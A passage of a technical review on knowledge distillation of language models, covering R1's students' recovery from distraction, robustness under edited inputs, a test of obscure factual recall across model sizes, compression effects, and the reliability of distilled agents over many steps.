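R1's students recover less often than most students of other teachers. Li and Goyal did not test R1 itself, so their results do not show whether its students lost the ability in distillation. When they did test a teacher, its students usually outperformed it. Both students of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, beat it on mathematics and on coding, and the small Qwen3 models beat Qwen3-32B, one of their two teachers. Small size does not explain the weakness of R1's students, since the model with the best score in the table has 1.7 billion parameters.

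Recovery depends heavily on where the distraction is inserted. R1-Qwen 32B recovered in 21.0 percent of cases when the distraction came at the beginning, and in 90.5 percent when it came 60 percent of the way through. Models usually restate the problem in their first lines. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning and repeated the test, R1-Qwen 32B's average rose from 69.8 to 84.7 percent, and the other three R1 students reached about 90 percent or more. Much of the weakness therefore comes from losing track of the question, and a harness could counter this by repeating the question.

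A second test, guidability, measures whether a model can finish a problem from a stronger model's partial reasoning. Li and Goyal took problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts and gave it the first 20 to 80 percent of the stronger model's correct reasoning. On the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten models tested, no model finished more than 9.2 percent, and R1's own students finished 3.0 to 9.2 percent. Scores were higher on each student's own hard problems, partly because the borrowed reasoning sometimes already contained the answer. R1-Qwen 1.5B, for example, scored 28.4 percent, but 25.6 percent of the borrowed passages included the answer. Reasoning from R1 helped its students only slightly more, if at all, than reasoning from the other two stronger models. The students could follow another model's reasoning, since with it they finished about 98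 percent of the problems they could already solve alone. On the hard problems, they seem to have lacked the ability to carry out the remaining steps.

### Weaknesses that pass from teacher to student

Because the models in these comparisons differ in starting point, training data and method as well as in teacher, Li and Goyal ran a controlled experiment. They picked three teachers with similar average scores on mathematics benchmarks but very different recoverability: QwQ-32B (79.7 percent), Qwen3-32B (71.8) and AM-Thinking-32B (33.4), which had the highest benchmark average of all 15 models. They fine-tuned the same two Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, separately on each teacher's solutions, including the reasoning, and used only solutions that reached the right answer.

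The students of all three teachers reached similar scores on MATH-500 and on guidability. But after 300 training steps, the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered from distractions significantly less often than the others, and a repeat with a 7-billion-parameter model gave the same result. The training text contained no wrong answers, so the students must have picked up the weakness from the way the teacher reasons. A developer who chooses a teacher by its benchmark scores could pass on such a weakness without noticing.

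Reinforcement learning closed the gap in recoverability between the AM-Thinking students and the students of the other two teachers. Li and Goyal took the AM-Thinking students at step 400, when further fine-tuning had stopped helping, and rewarded them for correct answers on mathematics problems. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 percent, while the benchmark score rose by 5.4 to 7.6 percent. They suggest that fine-tuning on correct solutions shows a model only successes, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failures and rewards it for recovering from them. They did not test this explanation, but two other models in their study fit it. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B are both R1-Qwen 1.5B after further reinforcement learning, and they recovered on mathematics in 82.4 and 88.0 percent of cases, against 60.6 percent for the original. On-policy distillation also trains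 a student on its own text, so it might help in the same way, but the experiment did not include it.

### Edited and hostile inputs

The worst recorded failure of R1's distilled models is on much shorter tasks. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 120 models on 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Its adversarial robustness score measures how well a model classifies sentences, for example as positive or negative, after small edits designed to mislead it, such as swapped words or distracting phrases. A separate out-of-distribution score uses texts rewritten in unusual styles, including Shakespearean and biblical English, or with added typing errors.

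| Model | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (May 2025 version) | 67.2 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before distillation | 56.9 | 79.4 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 7.9 | 30.5 |
| R1-Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 86.4 |

The Llama student did far worse than both its teacher and the model it started as. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to the training method. The loss for fine-tuning on a teacher's text, $-\ln p$, reaches zero only when the student gives the teacher's token a probability $p$ of 1, so, in their account, training pushes the student toward near-certainty about one continuation. The student then spreads its probability much less widely (its output entropy collapses), and a small change in the input can flip the answer. They argue that on-policy distillation would have corrected this, but that R1 and its students divide text into different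 tokens, which prevents the token-by-token comparison the method requires.

The argument does not hold for the loss in general. In the tea example, a student that matches the teacher's probabilities (0.70 for "cup", 0.20 for "mug" and 0.10 for "bowl") has an average loss of 0.80. An overconfident student that gives "cup" 0.98 and the others 0.01 each has an average loss of 1.40, because its loss is high whenever the teacher writes something else. Near-certainty lowers the loss only if the student memorizes particular samples. That can happen in a finite data set, where most long passages appear once, but the formula does not make it inevitable.

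The evidence Deniz and colleagues give for their explanation is also inconclusive. They compared the internal states of models before and after distillation on 50 of the edited sentences. The R1 students' states had almost no similarity to those of the original models (averages of 0.09 and 0.07, where 1 means the same direction), while students from another distillation method stayed much closer (0.83 and 0.53). This indicates that R1 distillation changed the models a great deal, but the comparison does not measure entropy. A reasoning model about to begin a chain of thought would also have a different internal state from a model about to answer.

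R1-Qwen3 8B, also a student of R1, scored almost exactly as well as its teacher, which is harder to explain with the theory. If DeepSeek trained it the same way as the earlier students, text-only distillation alone cannot have caused the collapse.

The low scores are suspicious because most of the classification tasks have only two possible answers, and random guessing would score close to 50 percent. A brittle model that flipped between answers would probably score near that too, so 2.6 percent suggests that the student mostly failed to give an answer the scoring program could accept. Deniz and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches a conclusion. The limit cannot be the whole explanation, since R1-Qwen3 8B coped with it. Scores on the unedited sentences would show whether the edits caused the failure. Until someone reports them, the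 result is good evidence that two released students do very badly on these tasks, but only weak evidence of the cause.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) did find narrower behavior in another student, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent whose choice of actions had 0.41 bits less entropy than that of its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the student's range of actions was narrower when it succeeded than when it failed. The study measured actions rather than token probabilities, and it did not test altered inputs.

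Loss of performance under attack is more clearly documented in distilled models of program code. The MetaCompress study used metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should not affect the result, such as renaming a variable in a program, and checks whether the model's output stays the same. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, MetaCompress also compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's and checked whether the student kept the teacher's high confidence. Both the survey and Wang report that under adversarial attack the students' performance fell by up to 285 percent more than their teachers'. At that rate, a student would lose 38.5 points where its teacher lost 10. Neither account gives an average. The survey also describes MORPH, a compression method that uses changed predictions on equivalent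 programs as a signal. Its models were 47 percent more robust than those of the best previous method, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

Training on reasoning can also change when a model declines to answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they started from. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, the safety score fell from 80 percent for the original models to 20 percent for distilled ones. The study also asked questions about news from 2023, which the models' training data covered, and from August to December 2025, after the data ended. A well-calibrated model would answer many of the 2023 questions and decline most of the 2025 ones. Models fine-tuned on written reasoning, which is essentially how DeepSeek made R1's students, declined 74 percent of the 2023 questions and 77 percent of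 the 2025 ones, and got almost none right in either set. Models trained by reinforcement learning declined the 2025 questions less often than the original models did. Because the baseline is the student's starting model, these figures show what the training damaged, not how much of a teacher's caution the student kept.

### Distillation that improves robustness

Not all the evidence points toward a loss. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) studied distillation during pretraining. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. It learned partly from the text and partly from the probabilities a teacher assigned to every possible next token. They repeated this with 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens.

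The researchers measured perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They tested the student on unseen pages from the same source and on 11 other collections of text, including scientific papers, court cases, news and program code. With 23 of the 24 teachers, the change from distillation was more favorable on the other collections than on the familiar source. The best result on unfamiliar text came from the 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, which improved the student's perplexity by 8.9 percent on unfamiliar text and 4.2 percent on familiar text.

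Distillation helped even when the teacher was no stronger than the student. A teacher with the same size and amount of training, differing only in its random starting point, improved the student's perplexity by 3.5 percent on unfamiliar text and 1.0 percent on familiar text. Some of the benefit must therefore come from learning from probabilities instead of single tokens.

Lu and Liu measure these gains against the same model trained without a teacher, so a student can improve and still be much worse than its teacher. The model trained without a teacher had a perplexity of 12.2 on familiar text and 15.7 on unfamiliar text, while the largest and longest-trained teacher scored 6.8 and 10.1. Distillation from that teacher closed only about 9 percent of the gap on familiar text and about 20 percent on unfamiliar text.

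Lu and Liu's training also differed from DeepSeek's in ways that could affect robustness. Their student learned from the teacher throughout pretraining, on ordinary documents, and in most runs it also learned from the documents directly. DeepSeek took models that were already capable and fine-tuned them on a single teacher's long solutions, and fine-tuning on a narrow kind of text can overwrite a model's existing abilities. This may explain the Llama student's fall from 56.9 to 2.6, if the fall is not an artifact of the scoring.

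Unfamiliar inputs also come in several kinds. A court case is unlike an educational web page, but nobody wrote it to mislead a language model, and predicting its next word does not require the model to abandon a line of reasoning. Distillation could make a student better at predicting court cases, and the student could still be led by an inserted passage to answer the wrong problem.

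## Obscure facts in models of different sizes

The weak GPQA results of R1's distilled students may mean that students learn methods more readily than facts from a teacher's written reasoning. GPQA can't confirm this, because its questions require both. A better test would include only questions that can't be answered by reasoning alone, such as the founding year of a small town.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, built a test of this kind and ran it on 201 models, from 135 million parameters up to the largest commercial systems. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, a company that makes an AI assistant, published the paper in April 2026 and a substantial revision in July.

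### Writing and sorting the questions

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82 percent of its candidate questions fell into the two easiest tiers, however obscure the prompt asked them to be, probably because a model can only write questions about facts it has stored. Li used outside records for the harder tiers. Wikidata, a public database of facts, supplied 557 questions, most often about founding years. Another 345 came from directories of computer-science papers. Each of these names a researcher and asks for the person's field, plus one paper, system, institution or co-author as evidence. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten.

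Each question's tier depends on which of six reference models, ordered by size, answer it correctly. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the tier 3 model answers it correctly and the smaller tier 2 model does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six missed. Li threw out about 15 percent of candidate questions because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which is usually a sign that the question is ambiguous.

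Li also removed researchers with very common names and questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as systematic chemical names. An automated check later flagged 89 more questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name, and removing them left 1,311. A correct answer scores 1, naming a researcher's field without any evidence scores a half, and wrong answers and refusals score 0. The overall score is the average of the seven tiers' scores.

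The table shows the percentage scores of three of Meta's Llama models. The last is a mixture-of-experts model with 402 billion parameters in total.

| Tier | Example | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 70B | Llama 4 Maverick, 402B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 88 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 31 | 81 | 90 |
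| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 7 | 57 | 80 |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 2 | 22 | 51 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 0 | 5 | 21 |
| 7 | Where the Bolshaya Khopa river ends | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Overall | | 31.8 | 52.2 | 64.3 |

The smallest model nearly matches the largest on common facts but falls far behind on obscure ones. The gap is wider on obscure facts by both score ratio and odds ratio. Maverick's odds of a correct answer are about 5 times the 3-billion-parameter model's in tier 1 and about 50 times in tiers 4 and 5.

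Some of this pattern is a product of the design, since Li sorted the questions by the size of the model that could answer them. But the tiers also reflect how little known the subjects are to people. For 78 of the Wikidata questions, visits to the subject's English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. The top tier is less informative, because SmolLM2-360M, a model with 362 million parameters, scored 18 percent there, twice Maverick's score, almost certainly through lucky guesses.

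### Score against size

Across 93 open models of known size, the score rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters. With $N$ in billions, Li's fitted line is

$$A = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

The line gives a score of 32 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 64 percent for one with 300 billion. It accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$), but it is much less precise for estimating size from a score. The 90 percent prediction interval for size extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a score of 64 percent could come from a model with anywhere from about 94 billion to 960 billion parameters.

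The line is also straight partly because of the test's design. The open reference models grow by factors of 4 to 15 from one tier to the next, so each such increase in size adds roughly one more tier's worth of points to a model's score. Still, other tests show a similar relationship. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, size accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores among ten open models.

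For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active ones ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41, over 41 models). Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token but scored 44.8, close to the 46.6 of the conventional Qwen3-32B and far above the 31.8 of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. A developer can therefore cut the computation per token without losing many facts, provided the whole model fits in memory.

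Some models score far from the line. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8, where the line predicts 63. With reasoning turned on, Flash scored 73.0 and V4-Pro, which is 5.6 times as large, scored 77.3. That gap is about 4 points, where the line predicts 12. So training data and methods matter too, and a smaller model can sometimes keep most of a larger one's facts.

### Closed models of unknown size

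The line is a poor guide to the size of any particular commercial model. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and reported two faults in a post on the forum LessWrong. The scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models. About 9 percent of the questions were also ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. The revised paper drops the deduction and estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

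Refusals add to the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5 percent and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 percent. Li attributes the drop to the newer model declining more questions. A refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer, so a cautious model's score understates what it has stored.

Models within one commercial family can be compared without knowing their sizes. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano all scored 99 percent in the easiest tier. In tier 4 they scored 92, 65 and 41 percent, and in tier 5 they scored 80, 25 and 5 percent. The two smaller models decline nearly every obscure question they can't answer, so they may know somewhat more than their scores reflect, but the drop is still steep.

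### How many facts fit in the weights

Li explains the line by distinguishing answers a model can derive from answers it has to store. A model that has learned long division can divide any two numbers, so one procedure covers an unlimited number of questions. The name Eliot, Maine, doesn't imply the year 1810, so a model can reliably give that year only if its weights hold it. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits.

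For the capacity of a weight, Li relies on two earlier estimates. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic facts and arrived at about 2 bits per parameter, while John Morris and colleagues arrived at about 3.6. If a model with $N$ parameters did nothing except store founding years, at 2 bits per parameter it could hold at most

$$F = \frac{2N}{9}$$

| Parameters | Facts at 2 bits per parameter | Facts at 3.6 bits per parameter |
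|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.67 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 300 billion | 67 billion | 120 billion |

No real model comes close to these limits, because the weights also have to hold grammar, reasoning skills and everything else that helps predict text, and because training stores facts inefficiently. Li cites an estimate by Xingyu Lu and colleagues that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. At 2 bits per parameter, a model that size could in principle hold 220 billion founding years, far more facts than Wikidata contains.

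The 3-billion-parameter Llama answered 2 percent of the tier 5 questions, although its weights could in principle hold 670 million founding years, so lack of space in the strict sense can't be why it missed the rest. More plausibly, facts compete for the weights during training, and the model retains those that the text repeats most often. Li argues that larger models also store facts that are repeated less often.

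By the same reasoning, Li divides a model's parameters into three parts: one for facts, one for procedures such as reasoning and tool use, and one for language. Better training can fit the same procedure into fewer weights, but it can't reduce the number of bits in a fact that nothing else implies. Nobody has measured the three parts separately, and many practical skills mix them. Fixing a failed training run, for example, takes general debugging skill and knowledge of what a particular error message means.

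### Progress at a fixed size

If the distinction is right, newer models should reason better than older ones of the same size without knowing more obscure facts. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding the release date to the fit. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change (95 percent interval −0.04 to +0.33).

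For comparison, Li used the "densing law", a published claim that models' ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that held for factual knowledge, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

Li then applied the same method to scores that developers had published on standard tests.

| Test | Open models | Share of variation due to size ($R^2$) | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
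|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 |

Over a year, GPQA scores for models of a given size rose by about 24 points, while scores on the two tests of plain factual recall barely changed. Leaked questions or tuning for well-known benchmarks may explain some of the gain on the standard tests, but they would have to account for a very large difference.

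The flat trend is the best-supported result in the paper. Benjamin and Lawrence, who severely criticized other parts of the paper, refitted the April data with separate baselines for each developer and each model family, without reasoning modes, without the reference models, and with both scoring methods. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero every time. Their check also addresses the concern that newer models might know more but refuse more often. The April scoring penalized wrong answers but not refusals, which favored cautious models, yet the trend was still flat.

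The interval is consistent with slow progress. Its upper end is about 4 points a year, which on the fitted line is the gain from making the model 1.8 times larger. The densing law would imply a factor of about 11 a year.

### What R1's students learned

None of this directly shows what distillation does, but the full results include R1 and two of its students.

| Test | R1 | Llama 70B student | Qwen 32B student | Odds ratio, R1 to Llama | Odds ratio, R1 to Qwen |
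|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, tier 3 | 96 | 85 | 70 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Facts, tier 4 | 87 | 66 | 24 | 3.4 | 21 |
| Facts, tier 5 | 68 | 36 | 8 | 3.8 | 24 |

Both students fell much further behind R1 on tier 4 and 5 questions than on mathematics or coding, by both score ratio and odds ratio. On AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, R1's odds of a correct answer were only 1.4 to 1.7 times the students' odds. The Qwen student beat the larger Llama student on the AIME but correctly answered about a third as many tier 4 questions.

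DeepSeek distilled R1 into Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 56.8 overall on Li's questions before distillation and 57.2 after. R1 scored 70.3, so distillation closed 3 percent of the gap. Even that gain could easily be chance, because each score has a standard error of about a point. It might also come from reasoning mode, since turning reasoning on raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. On these questions, the Llama student recalls facts like a model of its own size, regardless of how well it reasons.

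This is expected from training on R1's worked solutions, which probably contain few such facts. Distillation throughout pretraining might transmit more, because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities across a vast range of documents. The Gemma 3 models were trained that way, but they don't appear to have learned more facts than their size predicts. Their scores correspond to sizes of 25 billion parameters for the 27-billion model, 10 billion for the 12-billion model and 4 billion for the 4-billion model. The comparison is rough, because the line relating score to size includes other distilled models and individual scores scatter widely around it.

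### Pruning and quantization

Two experiments from the second half of 2026 each tested whether pruned and quantized models lose rare facts faster than common ones. Neither tested distillation, so they can't show whether distilled students lose rare facts faster.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions that groups facts by the popularity of their subjects. The uncompressed models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on popular facts than on the rest. After mild compression, such as storing weights in 4 bits, the models were still more accurate on popular facts but had lost a larger share of their original accuracy on them. For example, if accuracy fell from 45 to 36 percent on popular facts and from 15 to 13 percent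 on rare ones, the model would still know popular facts better, but it would have kept 80 percent of its original score on them and 87 percent on the rare ones.

Severe compression caused broad losses. Removing a quarter of the layers cut Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy from 26.0 to 2.3 percent, while the Qwen and Gemma models still scored 14.3 and 13.5 percent. Wu and colleagues also found that compressed models often stayed confident in answers that compression had made wrong.

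In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compressed six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared their scores on C-Eval, a large set of Chinese exam questions, and RoleEval, 6,000 questions about particular people and characters. They treat RoleEval as a test of long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that appear rarely in training text. The table gives Qwen2.5-32B's percentage scores, with the score ratio and then the odds ratio in parentheses.

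| Version | C-Eval (broad) | RoleEval (long-tail) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 88.2 | 60.2 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 87.0 (0.99, 1.1) | 57.5 (0.96, 1.1) |
| Half the weights removed, anywhere | 77.9 (0.88, 2.1) | 50.4 (0.84, 1.5) |
| Two of every four weights removed | 63.1 (0.72, 4.4) | 40.5 (0.67, 2.2) |

Ning and colleagues conclude from the score ratios that long-tail knowledge is more fragile than broad exam knowledge. By odds ratio, however, 4-bit quantization reduced both equally, and pruning reduced broad exam knowledge more. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so rarity may not explain the difference.

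The two studies give no clear evidence that pruning or quantization erases rare facts first. For R1's students, by contrast, both measures agreed. One likely reason for the difference is that a pruned model, unlike a student, inherits the original's weights. Ning and colleagues left out distillation because it also changes the architecture, the data and the training objective, so they couldn't trace a loss back to the original model.

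### Looking facts up

A model with a search tool doesn't need to remember when Eliot was founded. Li tested the models without search and excluded published scores from models that had used it. According to Li, Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, had earlier found that looking facts up works for unpopular subjects where a model's memory fails. An agent that can read documentation and papers while it works might need only a few extra steps to find a missing fact.

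But a model has to notice that it doesn't know a fact before it can search for it, and models differ greatly in how often they notice. When Google's smaller Gemma models missed a question in the three hardest tiers, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97 percent of the time and otherwise declined. GPT-5 mini and nano gave a wrong answer in only 3 to 4 percent of such cases. A small model can therefore learn to recognize what it doesn't know without storing more facts, and a developer who plans to rely on search should choose one that has learned this. Models do badly on founding years, because any plausible number looks like an answer. They got 37 to 47 percent of these questions wrong, compared with less than 1 percent for capital cities.

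Search also depends on knowing what to look for. A researcher who doesn't know that someone once fixed a similar training failure may not think to look up the details. Looking up one fact takes few tokens and little time, but an agent that has to do it at every step uses much more of both and fills its context with search results. Li's questions can't measure these effects, because each is about a single fact and identifies its subject.

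### How much of research is obscure facts

The questions also leave out machine learning, the field that matters most for AI research. Li excluded its researchers because text about their work is so plentiful in training data that models would do unusually well. A small audit supports this. Of the six machine-learning researchers it lists, even the least recognized, with only about 300 citations, was familiar to 43 percent of the models. Some computer systems researchers with far more citations were familiar to fewer than 20 percent. The sample is tiny, and the audit doesn't separate small models from large ones, but it suggests that small models lose less knowledge of machine learning than of the subjects in Li's questions.

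How often a fact appears in text seems to matter more than how famous its subject is. For the most prominent entities in the Wikidata questions, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent. By analogy, a small model may be able to name a well-known training method but not give the learning rate its inventors used or the condition under which the method fails.

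No study here measures how much of a researcher's knowledge is this obscure, but much of it probably isn't. The main algorithms, common software libraries and standard statistical checks appear in thousands of documents, so small models are likely to have stored them. Models of any size lack results from the past few months and a company's internal records unless the developer trains on them, so large and small models both need search to find these. The large model's advantage is in details that only a few papers or forum posts mention, such as a bug in an old version of a library, an experiment that someone tried and abandoned, or an appendix that explains why a benchmark is misleading.

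A developer could try to train those details into a small model on purpose. Suppose machine learning had a million relevant papers, each with 100 such facts, and each fact took 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts would take up 0.45 billion parameters, or 15 percent of a model with 3 billion. If real training stored facts only a hundredth as efficiently, they would need 45 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the model has.

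## Small agents trained on records of larger ones

An agent is a model that works over many steps, for example by writing a search query, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A developer can distill an agent much as DeepSeek distilled R1, using trajectories as the training text. A trajectory is the full record of the teacher's reasoning, tool calls and results on a task.

### Copying the teacher's actions

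Suppose the task is to find the year the composer of the *Enigma Variations* turned 30. The teacher reasons that it needs a birth year, searches for the composer and gets back a passage about Edward Elgar, born in 1857. It then writes a line of code to add 30 and answers with the result, 1887. The developer collects thousands of such trajectories, discards those with wrong answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

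The student learns to predict only what the teacher wrote, which here means the reasoning, the search query, the code and the final answer. The passage and the code's output stay in the student's context, but the developer masks them, which means leaving them out of the loss. Without masking, the student would practice making up search results. If $x$ is the task, $r_i$ and $a_i$ are the reasoning and action at step $i$, and $\tau_{<i}$ is everything before that step, including tool results, the loss is

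$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \ln p(r_i, a_i \mid x, \tau_{<i})$$

In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on records of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training tasks were 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require linking two facts, and 2,000 competition problems from MATH. The students could run Python code and search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and had at most five steps per task. For comparison, the researchers trained students of the same sizes on the teacher's reasoning text alone, without tools.

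They also made two refinements. First, the teacher scored 79.2 percent on MATH when it reasoned in text but only 69.2 percent as an agent, because it tended to start calculating before it had thought about the problem, so they began its trajectories with the opening of an ordinary step-by-step solution. Second, at test time the student wrote eight versions of each step, and the software discarded those that crashed and kept one with the most common result.

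The table gives average scores on new questions from the two training sources (in-domain) and on six other sets of factual and mathematical questions (out-of-domain).

| Model | Reasoning text, in-domain | Reasoning text, out-of-domain | Agent, in-domain | Agent, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B student | 20.9 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 17.9 |
| 1.5B student | 35.1 | 16.7 | 48.1 | 24.7 |
| 3B student | 44.3 | 22.2 | 54.8 | 30.5 |
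| 7B student | 51.8 | 27.5 | 61.1 | 36.6 |
| 32B teacher | 58.0 | 33.4 | 62.8 | 40.4 |

Averaged over all eight tests, each student agent did at least as well as the next larger student that only reasoned in text. The 0.5-billion-parameter agent scored 21.9 against 21.2 for the 1.5-billion text student, and the 3-billion agent scored 36.6 against 33.5 for the 7-billion one. Some of this advantage comes from the eight attempts per step. Without them, the smallest agent scored 19.9, below the 1.5-billion text student, but the 1.5- and 3-billion agents still scored slightly higher than the next larger text students.

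Access to tools also explains some of the advantage, but small models could not use them well without training. With the same tools and only instructions, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 21.2, and basic agent distillation raised its average to 33.6. On MATH, where the models had already been trained heavily to solve problems in text, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 67.8, below the text student's 72.6.

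The 3-billion-parameter agent kept 87 percent of the teacher agent's score in-domain and 76 percent out-of-domain. The odds ratios are 1.4 and 1.5, so most of the difference between those percentages reflects how hard the tests are. Smaller agents searched less often and tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer. This is a problem for developers who hope search will make up for a small model's missing facts.

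### How small errors add up

Few of these tasks are long enough for a small difference in reliability to matter much. As in the earlier example of a 50-step chain, the table uses the formula $p^n$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each step right and $n$ is the number of steps. It compares, at three lengths, a teacher that gets 99 percent of steps right with a student that gets 97 percent right.

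| Steps | Teacher | Student | Score ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 97 | 0.98 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 90 | 74 | 0.82 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 5 | 0.13 | 11.6 |

The student's success rate is 2 percentage points below the teacher's over one step and 32 points below over a hundred. The teacher's chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, and the student's after 23.

The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar model, with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human, fits agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. In 2026, Ord abandoned that view, concluding that agents' hazard rates, their chances of failing at each moment, "systematically decline as the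 task goes on".

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data can't support that conclusion either. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of failing at every step on half of its tasks and a 10 percent chance on the other half. Its average failure rate across the tasks still running falls from 5.5 percent at the first step to 2.2 percent after 20 steps, because by then it has failed most of the hard tasks. A plot of success against task length would make the agent appear to become more reliable as it works.

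Running the same task more than once helps separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a 10-step task is as likely as succeeding once at a 20-step task of the same kind. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding at the 20-step task is less likely. Zhao applied this test to data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The results suggested a rising failure rate for the five frontier models in an earlier release of the data. In a later release, the result depended on how the evaluators had obtained the human completion times. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues, which these data can't confirm.

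Mittal (2026, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*) avoided the problem of mixed tasks by generating tasks of different lengths. In one set, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and must inspect each item to find the next. The table shows the percentage of chains that each of five models, out of the nine, completed. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably represents about 15 attempts.

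| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |

Most of these models date from 2024, and current ones can handle much longer chains, but the pattern is still useful. The small and large models score about the same at 2 links, far apart at 8, and close together again at 16, where nearly all of them fail. An evaluator who tested only very short or very long chains would miss the gap. Scores also fall faster than the formula predicts. At a constant failure rate, Qwen2.5-72B's 87 percent on 8 links implies 76 percent on 16, but it scored 13 percent.

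Across all task types, a constant-rate curve still fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Mittal takes this as a sign of a rising failure rate, but an agent that rarely recovers from errors would show such a decline even if its chance of making a first error stayed constant.

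Shortening the agent's history made the odds of success fall faster as the number of steps grew, in the three task types where Mittal tried it. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds by about 36 percent with the full history and 50 percent with a shortened one. The harness decides how much history the agent sees, so it can affect how quickly the odds fall.

An agent can also correct errors by voting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a scheme that samples answers to each step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead. In the worst case, all the wrong samples agree with one another, and the right answer wins with probability

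$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

Setting $k=3$ raises the 97 percent student's accuracy on each step to 99.997 percent, and it completes 99.7 percent of 100-step tasks. It needs about 3.2 samples per step, so it would be a better choice than the unaided teacher if each of its samples cost less than a third as much as the teacher's.

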